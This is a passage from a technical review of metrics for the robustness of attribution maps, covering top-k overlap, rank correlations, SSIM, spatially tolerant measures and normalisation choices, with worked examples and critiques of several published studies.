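The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, to the difference between two features' scores. With mean scores of 0.15 and 0.10 and standard deviations of 0.01, the features keep their order at least 92 per cent of the time. If the gap between the means shrinks to 0.01, the bound guarantees nothing. The proof extends the guarantee to the whole top-k set by adding up the failure probabilities for every pair with one feature inside the set and one outside. An image with 1,000 pixels in the top-k set has about 49 million such pairs, so near-ties are almost unavoidable.

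The bound applies to reruns on a fixed input. It would also apply to random perturbations if the scores changed independently, but the scores of neighbouring pixels often change together.

Conti and colleagues found a similar effect when they looked for the longest list of top features that stayed reliably ordered across repeated runs. The list became shorter when they packed more synthetic features into a fixed range of importance, from 0 to 0.4. A method that spreads importance evenly can therefore score worse than one that concentrates it, even if their importance values fluctuate by the same amount.

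Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, examined whether changes in the top set are only swaps at the cutoff. They ran SHAP five times on each input with different samples of background data, which supply the values for absent features. For a transformer neural network on the credit-scoring dataset Give Me Some Credit, 49 per cent of the comparisons between runs exceeded their threshold for top-3 Jaccard distance, and 0 per cent, after rounding, exceeded their threshold for l2 distance.

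The thresholds account for part of this contrast. The l2 threshold comes from a model that reallocates importance at random among the features, so a distance has to be large to exceed it. The Jaccard threshold comes from a Mallows model, which starts from one shared ranking and makes a reordering less likely the more pairs it reverses. With the settings used, that threshold is about 0.3, but replacing one feature in a set of three gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5. The 49 per cent is therefore the share of comparisons in which the set of top three features changed at all.

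Their check on the leading feature is more informative. With the same type of model, the feature with the highest average importance kept first place in 96 to 97 per cent of runs on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, so most of the changes in the top three must have occurred below first place. On Give Me Some Credit, it kept first place in only 70 per cent of runs, so swaps between third and fourth place can't explain the instability there.

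### Why unimportant pixels dominate a full ranking

Rank correlation over all features needs no cutoff, but it gives every feature equal weight. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 1,000 pixels make up 2 per cent of the terms in Spearman's sum. The other 98 per cent often have similar scores near zero, so small changes can reorder them.

Two artificial changes to a map with 50,176 pixels show how far the measures can diverge:

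| Change | Top-1,000 overlap | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1,000 pixels keep their ranks and all others shuffle at random | 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Pixels ranked 1–1,000 trade places with those ranked 1,001–2,000 | 0% | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

In the first case, a user who looks only at the highlighted pixels sees no change, but both correlations are close to zero. In the second, every highlighted pixel is new, but both correlations are almost perfect.

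Milder versions of this occur with real attribution methods. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) resampled the rows of a synthetic vehicle dataset 100 times and compared the resulting feature rankings. Kendall correlation was 0.22 over all features, but the top eight features were always the same, and Kendall correlation among those eight was 0.98. Judged by the full-ranking correlation alone, the explanation would have looked very unstable.

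Weighted correlations are a compromise between the two measures. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* describes earlier work that weights each swap in Kendall's count by $1/k$, where $k$ is the rank involved, so that a swap near the top counts more than one near the bottom. This approach requires choosing weights instead of a cutoff.

### The study that set the standard

Ghorbani and colleagues established top-k overlap and rank correlation as the usual measures for attacks on explanations. They used 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and explained the predictions of SqueezeNet, a small pretrained image classifier. The explanation methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.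 For each image, they compared the explanations before and after perturbation by computing the Spearman correlation over all pixels and the overlap between the 1,000 top-ranked pixels.

The baseline perturbation was random sign noise, which raises or lowers each pixel by exactly the perturbation size. At size 8, the average top-1,000 overlap was below 30 per cent for all three methods, so on average more than 700 of the 1,000 most important pixels left the top set. This happened even though the noise was not chosen to change the explanation.

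An attack can't follow the gradient of either measure, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the ranks unchanged and the gradient is then zero. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used smooth substitutes. One attack lowers the total importance of the pixels that were originally in the top $k$. Another moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by importance. Both take 300 small steps and return the image whose map changes most among those that keep the original label. A third attack increases the importance of a chosen region, but it has no average score because every image needs its own target.

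The first two attacks had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation, and both did far more damage than random noise. They didn't significantly change the model's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The same held on CIFAR-10, where Ghorbani and colleagues used the top 100 and a network they had trained. Maps for these smaller images were more robust than those for ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of input dimensions.

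An appendix to Ghorbani and colleagues' paper adds a third measure, the distance that the map's centre of mass moves. They found that this shift tracked the perceived change in the map better than top-k overlap or rank correlation did, though they support this with example maps rather than viewer ratings. In the paper's most quoted result, random noise pushed the overlap below 30 per cent, but it did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Top-k overlap counts a pixel as lost even when a neighbouring pixel takes its place, a change that a viewer may not notice. Integrated Gradients was also the most robust method when measured by centre-of-mass shift.

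They also applied the rank measures to influence functions, which score training images by how much each one affected a prediction. The test used 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers and a classifier whose final layer they had trained on 1,000 images. After an attack of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about size 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

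To explain the fragility, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a simple model $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. If every input feature moves slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up, and the relative change in the gradient grows with the number of features. The gradient of this model is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, so all its entries grow or shrink by the same factor. Their ranks therefore stay the same, and top-k overlap and both correlations remain at 1. The analysis accounts for changes in magnitude, but ranks can change only in a model with several such units whose weights point in different directions.

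Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the original and perturbed images' attribution maps to the network itself, rather than to a fault in the attribution methods. A gradient map correctly describes the network's local sensitivity at both images.

### Kendall correlation and cosine similarity

Rank correlations have no useful gradient, so they can't be used directly as a training objective. Wang and Kong propose cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two attribution maps, as a smooth replacement for Kendall correlation. They say that all earlier studies of attribution robustness use Kendall correlation as a key measure, but one of the studies they list, by Ghorbani and colleagues, uses Spearman correlation.

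Their theorem concerns an original map $Y$ with random positive scores and a comparison map $X$ with non-negative scores. If $X$ changes in steps that each swap two of its scores or shrink one, and no step raises its cosine similarity with $Y$, then its expected Kendall correlation with $Y$, averaged over the maps $Y$ that satisfy this condition, never rises either. In a simulation with 10,000 features, they compared 1,000 random vectors with a fixed one and found that cosine similarity and Kendall correlation rose together. But they also show three perturbed images whose maps lie at the same l1 distance from the original map and have very different Kendall correlations with it.

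The theorem is about averages and doesn't rule out exceptions for individual maps. A near-tie again causes the metrics to disagree when the original map is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Swapping the first two scores gives a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.33. Changing the map to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) instead lowers the cosine similarity to 0.78 and leaves the Kendall correlation at 1.

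Training results also suggest that the relation tends to hold. Wang and Kong added a penalty for low cosine similarity to three existing training methods and tested each on three datasets. Under attack, Kendall correlation improved in eight of the nine comparisons and top-k overlap in seven. On MNIST, the largest gain in Kendall correlation was from 0.21 to 0.45, but adding the penalty to ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, lowered the correlation from 0.18 to 0.16.

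Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, go further and prove lower bounds on cosine similarity for maps averaged over random neighbours of the input. Such a bound does not guarantee a high Kendall correlation, as the three-feature example shows. The rank measures also disagreed in one of their experiments, though the differences were small. On a network trained with the cosine penalty, averaging the Integrated Gradients maps raised top-k overlap from 0.840 to 0.846 but lowered Kendall correlation from 0.784 to 0.761.

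### Clipped correlations and short texts

An average rank correlation can also depend on how negative values are handled. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced words in movie reviews and news articles with near-synonyms and compared the word-importance scores from Integrated Gradients and LIME before and after. They set negative Spearman correlations to zero before averaging. They argued that a negative correlation makes no sense when one is only comparing differences in rank, and that it can spuriously lower the average.

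This reason is not convincing, because a correlation of −0.8 means that the words that mattered most now tend to matter least, which is a larger change than a random reshuffle. Clipping also raises the average score for random rankings. For a ten-word sentence, random rankings have an average Spearman correlation of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.33, and clipping raises the average to about 0.13. For an image with 50,176 pixels, the standard deviation is below 0.005, so clipping makes almost no difference to random rankings. A clipped average for short texts is therefore inflated relative to an unclipped average for images.

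Sinha and colleagues also report the overlap of the top 50 per cent of words, for which the chance level is 0.50. Correcting for chance reduces an overlap of 0.60 on this measure to 0.20. The same correction reduces an overlap of 0.30 among the top 1,000 pixels of an image only slightly, to 0.29, so the corrected value is higher for the pixels than for the words.

They discard texts of two words or fewer, partly because very short texts can distort the averages. With two words, Spearman correlation can only be 1 or −1. With three, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring words in one of two identical rankings lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

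## How do structural similarity and other position-aware measures work?

Top-k overlap and rank correlation treat an image as a list of separate pixels, so they don't measure how far importance has moved. In the grids below, each 1 is an important pixel. The original map highlights a vertical line, which moves one column to the right in the second map and three columns in the third.

```
Original      Moved by 1    Moved by 3
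0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0 1
```

Few viewers would notice a one-pixel move in a full-size image. Yet the one-column and three-column moves both reduce the top-5 overlap to 0, give a Spearman correlation of −0.25 and put the map at the same l2 distance from the original. The shift in centre of mass does distinguish them, because it is one column for the first move and three for the second. Ghorbani and colleagues found this measure closest to what viewers perceive, but it would miss a line that split in two and moved equally far in both directions.

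### The SSIM formula

Structural similarity (SSIM) is the most common alternative for image maps. Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced it in 2004 to judge the quality of distorted photographs. It compares two images $A$ and $B$ one small window at a time. With $m$ for the mean score in a window, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance between the two maps,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \underbrace{\frac{2m_Am_B + C_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+C_1}}_{\text{brightness}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_B + C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{AB} + C_2/2}{\sigma_A\sigma_B+C_2/2}}_{\text{pattern}}$$

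The brightness factor is 1 when the two windows have the same mean, and the contrast factor is 1 when they have the same spread. The pattern factor is close to the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. If a perturbation doubles every score in a window, the pattern factor stays at 1, but the brightness and contrast factors each fall to about 0.8. SSIM is then about 0.64, whereas every rank measure would be 1.

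The window slides across the image, and the final score is the average over its positions. The original version uses an 11 by 11 window that gives more weight to the central pixels. The default in scikit-image, a widely used Python library, is a 7 by 7 window that weights all pixels equally.

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. By convention $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values, such as 255 for ordinary photographs.

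SSIM doesn't solve the problem of the shifted line. With the whole grid as one window, it gives about −0.25 for both moves, because the covariance compares each pixel with the pixel in the same place. SSIM stays high after a shift only if the map's features are broad compared with the shift. For example, a one-pixel shift leaves a correlation of 0.87 if the scores rise and fall in smooth waves 12 pixels long, but 0 if the waves are 4 pixels long. SSIM therefore tends to favour attribution methods that produce smooth maps.

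### Why the value range matters

A photograph has a known value range, but an attribution map often doesn't. Raw gradients may all lie within a few hundredths of zero, and if $L$ is much larger than the actual spread of the scores, the constants swamp the data. Suppose the scores in a window have a standard deviation of 0.01 in both maps and the means are equal:

| Assumed range $L$ | $C_2$ | SSIM of unrelated patterns | SSIM of exactly opposite patterns |
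|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | −0.91 |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 255 | 58.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving $L$ at 255 for such maps makes every attribution method appear perfectly stable, so a paper that reports SSIM should state the assumed range.

Blank areas cause a milder version of the same problem. If both maps are zero throughout a window, every factor is 1, so the window scores 1. If the highlighted object touches only 10 per cent of the windows, the average can still be 0.90 even when the object's pattern changes completely.

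Negative scores cause a different problem, because SSIM was designed for brightness values, which can't be negative. Suppose the scores in a window have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a perturbation reverses every sign. The brightness factor and the pattern factor both become negative, so their product is positive. With $L = 2$, SSIM is 0.90, even though the features that supported the prediction now count against it.

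### SSIM in attribution studies

*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) uses SSIM to evaluate attacks that alter an image so that its attribution map resembles a target map chosen by the attacker. SSIM between the original and altered images should be high if the change is hard to see. High SSIM between the altered image's attribution map and the target map means that the attack succeeded.

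In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) examined how maps change with a method's settings, such as LIME's random seed or the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: two ordinary networks and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes. They compared maps by SSIM, Spearman correlation and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients. These histograms count edge directions within small cells, so an edge can move slightly within its cell without changing the counts much.

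They also added random noise to the images and compared the plain gradient maps before and after. By all three measures, the maps of the adversarially trained networks were more stable. Their average Spearman correlation was about 36 times as high as that of the ordinary networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below about 0.03, close to the value expected for unrelated maps.

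### Noise does well in randomisation tests

In the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, which also uses SSIM, low similarity counts in the attribution method's favour. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, prove that this rewards noise. Their proof starts by multiplying the contrast and pattern factors together, which gives

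$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

If the means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when $\sigma_{AB} = 0$. The brightness factor has an absolute value of at most 1, so this minimum is at most $C_2/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)$. With standard deviations of 0.2 and a value range of 1, this bound is about 0.01. A map of independent random numbers has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so it reaches the minimum without using the model.

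The same reasoning applies to Spearman correlation, which is the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible value is 0, and random maps reach it on average. The theorem excludes negative correlation, which occurs in some real pairs of maps, but Binder and colleagues point out that noise still gets a very small absolute SSIM in that case.

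Switching to squared error doesn't help. For two unrelated maps with a mean of zero and a mean square of 1, the expected squared error is 2. In experiments, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value after randomisation, so they did well on the test. Gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise.

The theorem may help explain why two kinds of test conflict. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. By this test, Guided Backpropagation identified the important regions better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both in randomisation tests. They attribute part of the conflict to the randomisation, which leaves the lower layers intact and so shouldn't change the map completely. They recommend using randomisation tests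 only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Noise does badly in stability tests

A stability test uses the same measures but rewards high similarity, so noise now lowers the score, whatever its source. Suppose each map is a pattern with variance $s^2$ plus fresh, independent noise with variance $n^2$. If the patterns for an input and its neighbour have correlation $\rho$, the correlation between the full maps is

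$$\rho\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

SSIM is close to this correlation when the means match and the constants are small. If the pattern doesn't change but the noise is as strong as the pattern, the correlation is 0.5. A noise-free method whose pattern did change, with $\rho = 0.5$, gets the same score.

For a random method such as LIME, rerunning it on the unperturbed input can distinguish the two cases. The correlation between the two runs estimates $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$. If this correlation and the correlation after the perturbation are both 0.5, their ratio is 1, so the pattern itself hasn't changed.

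The correction doesn't work for plain gradients, because a rerun returns an identical map. The noise in these maps comes from jumps in the network's own derivatives, so an accurate gradient map gets a low stability score. Averaging the maps from noisy copies of the input can raise the score without any change to the network. If the noise is independent across 50 copies, averaging divides its variance by 50, and the correlation in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

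Such a rise in similarity is hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained counterpart. As they increased the number of noisy copies from none to 800, the SSIM between the maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4. Smoothing made the maps of two different networks look more alike, which could mislead anyone using them to compare the networks.

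Each kind of test therefore misses a failure that the other detects. Pure noise passes a randomisation test but fails a stability test. A map that only traces the edges in the photograph passes a stability test, because small perturbations barely move the edges, but fails a randomisation test, because it doesn't depend on the weights. Running both tests detects both extremes but doesn't show how to rank the methods in between.

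### Counting near misses

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue that top-k overlap penalises harmless local shifts so heavily that even random noise looks like a strong attack. Their measures count a pixel as preserved if a top-ranked pixel of the other map lies nearby. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Robust Attributions Require Rethinking Robustness Metrics*.)

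Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the perturbation and $T$ the top $k$ after it. Draw a square window of $2w+1$ by $2w+1$ pixels around each pixel in a set, and let $N_w$ be all the pixels that these windows cover. Then

$$\mathrm{Precision}_w = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall}_w = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels with an original one nearby. At $w = 0$, both equal top-k overlap. At $w = 1$, both are 1 when the line in the grid moves one column and 0 when it moves three.

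For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window before computing the ranks. They prove that this averaging never increases the l2 distance between two maps. Widening the window also never lowers precision or recall. A tolerant score is therefore at least as high as the overlap for any two maps, even unrelated ones, so only the size of the increase is informative.

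The following averages are for Integrated Gradients on normally trained networks. The attack is the one by Ghorbani and colleagues that lowers the importance of the pixels originally ranked highest. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Flower contains photographs of 128 by 128 pixels.

| Dataset and window | Perturbation | Top-k overlap | Recall | Precision | Recall with diversity |
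|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $w=1$ | Attack | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, $w=1$ | Attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Flower, $w=2$ | Attack | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Flower, $w=2$ | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, $w=3$ | Attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, $w=3$ | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

On ImageNet, random noise replaced more than two-thirds of the top pixels, but 85 per cent of the new ones lay within three pixels of an old one. The deliberate attack moved most of the importance more than three pixels. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the apparent fragility of attribution maps comes from fragile metrics. Their ImageNet figures support this for random noise but not for attacks.

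The MNIST row shows why the measure needs both precision and recall. Nearly every original top pixel still had a top pixel beside it, but 38 per cent of the new top pixels had no original top pixel nearby, which would not have been visible from precision alone.

Even the figures under attack may be too favourable, because the attack targets the original top pixels and its objective does not reward moving importance far. Kamath and colleagues also built an attack on the tolerant measure, but it was weaker than the original one. They regard stronger attacks of this kind as an open problem.

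Tolerance can also change whether a training method appears to affect stability. With random noise on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the top-k overlap of a ResNet-50's Integrated Gradients maps from 0.26 to 0.19, which suggests that the training made the maps less stable. But tolerant recall rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73, suggesting almost no effect on stability.

### The diversity requirement and its chance level

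In the last column of the table, the top $k$ pixels are also chosen differently. Kamath and colleagues observe that the top pixels often cluster in one small region even when several parts of the image matter. They therefore take the highest-scored pixel, exclude every other pixel in the window around it, take the highest-scored pixel that remains, and repeat until they have $k$ pixels.

This procedure does not always find the set of spaced-out pixels with the highest total importance, although they claim it does. Suppose three adjacent pixels score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, all others score 0.1, and $w = 1$. To choose two pixels, the procedure takes the middle one, which rules out its neighbours, and then one that scores 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Choosing the two outer pixels would give 1.0.

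A larger difficulty is that spaced-out pixels cover so much of the image that unrelated maps also score highly. If $k$ pixels fall at random in an image of $d$ pixels, the chance that any given pixel lies within $w$ of one of them is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{(2w+1)^2}{d}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, this is 78 per cent for Flower at $w=2$ and 61 per cent for the 227 by 227 ImageNet images at $w=3$. The diversity rule keeps the windows apart, which raises the coverage to roughly 75 per cent for ImageNet. Two maps of pure noise would therefore score about 0.75. The average under attack was 0.73, so the high score is not evidence that anything in the map survived the attack.

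Results were similar for layer-wise relevance propagation on the ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Under random noise, overlap was 0.10 and tolerant recall was 0.25. The diversity rule raised tolerant recall to 0.75, again about the level of noise. Tolerant scores are easier to trust without the diversity rule, because real top pixels cluster and cover less of the image. But like top-k overlap, these scores need a baseline from unrelated photographs.

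Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of Flower images before and after a perturbation, and report that 70 per cent of the results agreed with tolerant precision and 30 per cent with top-k overlap. This is weak evidence because they counted a response as agreeing with tolerant precision if the person found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. So a person who could see that the map had changed might count in favour of a measure that registered no change.

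### When a small shift matters

Spatial tolerance can hide changes that matter. Suppose an attribution map highlights a 5 × 5 pixel lesion, and $k = 25$. After a perturbation, the map instead highlights an equally large block of healthy tissue right beside it. Top-k overlap is 0, but at $w = 3$ precision and recall are both 0.60, because three of the block's five columns lie within three pixels of the lesion. If the new top pixels instead form a ring around the lesion, both scores can be 1, although the map no longer highlights any of the lesion.

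The ring probably does little harm, since a doctor would still look at the right place, but the block could lead a doctor to biopsy the wrong place. If an X-ray image 36 centimetres wide is shrunk to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres, so a tolerance of three pixels allows a shift of almost 5 millimetres. The window should therefore depend on the smallest structure that matters to the user. Reporting the score for several windows, as Kamath and colleagues do in some of their plots, lets readers apply their own limit.

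One of their examples suggests that tolerance can also hide visible changes. They added two kinds of random noise to an MNIST digit and described one of the resulting maps as visibly less similar to the original than the other. At $w = 1$, the tolerant score was 1.0 for the less similar map and 0.99 for the other. Top-k overlap matched the visual ranking, with scores of 0.62 and 0.68 respectively.

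Kamath and colleagues restrict their study to images, which makes sense because column order in tabular data is often arbitrary. In a loan dataset with the columns income, debt, years in current job and savings, a tolerance of one column would treat a shift in attribution from income to debt as harmless, but not a shift from income to savings. Sorting the columns alphabetically would make income and savings neighbours and change the result, even though the data and the model stayed the same. SSIM has the same problem because its windows also depend on column order.

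Nearby words aren't interchangeable, even though word order carries meaning. In "not good", moving importance from "not" to "good" changes the explanation completely. For text and tables, a tolerant measure would have to define neighbours by what the features mean. It could reasonably treat monthly salary and annual salary as the same reason for a loan decision, wherever they appear in the table.

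## How does normalising the attribution map change the score?

Researchers usually rescale attribution maps, remove their signs, or do both before comparing them, and these steps can reduce a large measured change to zero. In the table below, one perturbation doubles every score in the map (3, 2, 1), and another reverses every sign in the map (3, −2, 1).

| Treatment of each map | Measure | (3, 2, 1) → (6, 4, 2) | (3, −2, 1) → (−3, 2, −1) |
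|---|---|---|---|
| None | l2 distance | 3.74 | 7.48 |
| Divide by its l2 norm | l2 distance | 0 | 2 |
| Divide by the sum of its absolute scores | l2 distance | 0 | 1.25 |
| Divide by its largest absolute score | l2 distance | 0 | 2.49 |
| None | Spearman correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Take absolute values | Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by any of the three divisors makes the doubled map identical to the original, and taking absolute values does the same for the map with reversed signs. Cosine similarity and the rank measures don't depend on scale, so the choice of divisor matters mainly for SSIM and for distance-based metrics such as max-sensitivity. Taking absolute values can change the score on every metric.

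### When the whole map doubles

The values in a gradient map can double when the prediction barely changes. Suppose a loan model sums weighted features and converts the total into a probability of approval $p$ with the logistic function. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.0196, so every attribution roughly doubles, although the features matter in the same proportions. The gradient of the logit is $w$ in both cases. Gevaert and colleagues compute attributions for logits, so this doubling would not affect their results.

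Normalising away the doubling is harmless if only relative importance matters. But if someone uses the gradient to estimate how much an extra £1,000 of income would raise the probability, the second map gives an estimate twice as large as the first, and a metric that shows no change would be misleading.

Captum takes an intermediate approach and divides by the original map's norm, which makes the score a relative change. Doubling a map gives a score of 1, but halving it gives 0.5, so the score depends on which input counts as the original. The score can also become very large if the original map is close to zero, as gradients are where a model's output has flattened out. If the original map has a norm of 0.001 and the perturbed map has a norm of 1, the score is about 1,000. Captum replaces a norm of exactly zero with 1 to avoid division by zero, but it leaves very small norms unchanged.

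### Concentrated and diffuse maps

The divisor can also favour or penalise methods that spread importance widely. Suppose method A puts all the importance on one pixel and method B spreads it evenly over 100 pixels. After a perturbation, each method assigns all its importance to pixels that had none before.

| Scaling | Distance | Method A (1 pixel) | Method B (100 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | l2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
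| Sum of absolute scores | l1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute scores | l2 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Largest absolute score | l2 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| l2 norm | l-infinity | 1 | 0.1 |

Methods A and B get equal scores when the scaling and the distance use the same norm. If the norms differ, B can look ten times more or ten times less stable than A.

Some published versions of max-sensitivity have such mismatches. Gevaert and colleagues scale each map to unit norm and then take the largest difference at any single pixel. If the unit norm is l2, two maps of unrelated Gaussian noise score about 0.17 on a 784-pixel digit and about 0.03 on a 224 by 224 image. A low score for a large image may therefore mean only that the map has many pixels. The Python benchmarking library attribench instead divides each map by its largest absolute score and then takes the l2 distance, which penalises diffuse maps.

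Dividing by the maximum also lets a single pixel set the scale for the whole map. If the top score in (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) doubles, the rescaled map becomes (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The three scores that stayed the same appear to have halved, and the one that doubled appears unchanged.

Quantus also offers division by the square root of the map's average squared score. Applied to a whole map, this makes every entry $\sqrt d$ times larger than scaling to unit l2 norm would, where $d$ is the number of features. For an MNIST digit the factor is 28, so a distance of 0.5 between two unit-norm maps becomes 14.

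### Reading a unit-norm distance as an angle

When both maps have unit l2 norm, the distance between them depends only on the angle between them. Let $u$ and $v$ be the scaled maps and $s$ the distance. Expanding the square gives

$$s^2 = \|u - v\|_2^2 = \|u\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2 - 2\,u^\top v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

because each norm is 1 and $u^\top v$ is the cosine similarity. Therefore

$$s = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}, \qquad \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

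The cosine can't be lower than −1, so $s$ can't exceed 2. If neither map has negative scores, the cosine can't be lower than 0, and the limit drops to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

The distance doesn't change linearly with the cosine. A cosine of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.14, 0.9 gives 0.45, and 0.5 gives 1. Two unrelated signed maps with many pixels have a cosine near 0 and a distance near 1.41, so a signed score of 1.41 means the original pattern is gone. A score close to 2 means most of the importance has changed sign.

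Converting published scores to cosines makes them easier to interpret. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of 1.16 for the gradient multiplied by the input, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.33. SmoothGrad lowers the score to 0.59, a cosine of about 0.83. These cosines are for the worst of the 50 neighbours sampled for each image. They are slightly too high because the published scores are averages over images, and converting an average distance gives an upper limit on the average cosine.

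Taking absolute values changes the score that unrelated maps get. For Gaussian noise, it raises the expected cosine between two unrelated maps from 0 to $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ and lowers the distance from 1.41 to 0.85. A distance of 0.85 would thus indicate considerable similarity between signed maps, but between absolute maps it could mean that the maps are unrelated.

### Scores that should be impossible

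Yeh and colleagues write in the appendix to their paper that they scaled the explanations to unit norm before calculating sensitivity. Yet one table in the appendix lists scores above 2 for an ordinary MNIST network: 2.32 for the gradient, 2.05 for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for Guided Backpropagation. Two maps of length 1 are never more than 2 apart in the norm used to scale them, so a different network or a larger perturbation couldn't explain these scores.

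The paper's main results give much lower figures of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.58 for the same three methods on MNIST. Both tables have identical rows for SHAP and for Square, a method Yeh and colleagues designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed. The gradient's infidelity is also similar, at 2.42 in the appendix and 2.38 in the main results. Yeh and colleagues calculate infidelity after multiplying each map by the factor that best fits the model's output, so a missing normalisation step would not change it.

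The most likely explanation is that the gradient-based rows in the appendix come from maps without the stated scaling, or from a distance in a different norm. This is an inference, as the paper doesn't mention either difference. The two tables don't differ by a single factor, because the appendix figures are about four times the main ones for the plain methods and more than six times for their SmoothGrad versions.

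The mismatch matters because the appendix table is evidence that adversarial training makes explanations more stable. The gradient's score on the adversarially trained network is 0.21, which is an elevenfold improvement on 2.32 but less than a threefold improvement on 0.56. Yeh and colleagues' analysis suggests that adversarial training favours small gradients, which produce smaller raw distances even if their pattern is just as unstable. That adversarial training improves stability seems more certain than how much it does so, since the scores for SHAP and Square also fell, from 0.35 to 0.23 and from 0.24 to 0.11 respectively.

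### The dispute over zeros and signs

Normalisation was also central to a dispute about the parameter-randomisation test. An early version of the test appeared in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random weights produce maps visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. It measured the quantitative similarity with Spearman correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the maps mostly reflect low-level image features, which a network's architecture can pick out even without training.

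Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, reply that the similarity came from how the workshop paper processed the maps. They examine only Integrated Gradients on MNIST. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so the maps of any two networks share those zeros. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, these zeros tie for last place in both maps, which alone produces a high rank correlation.

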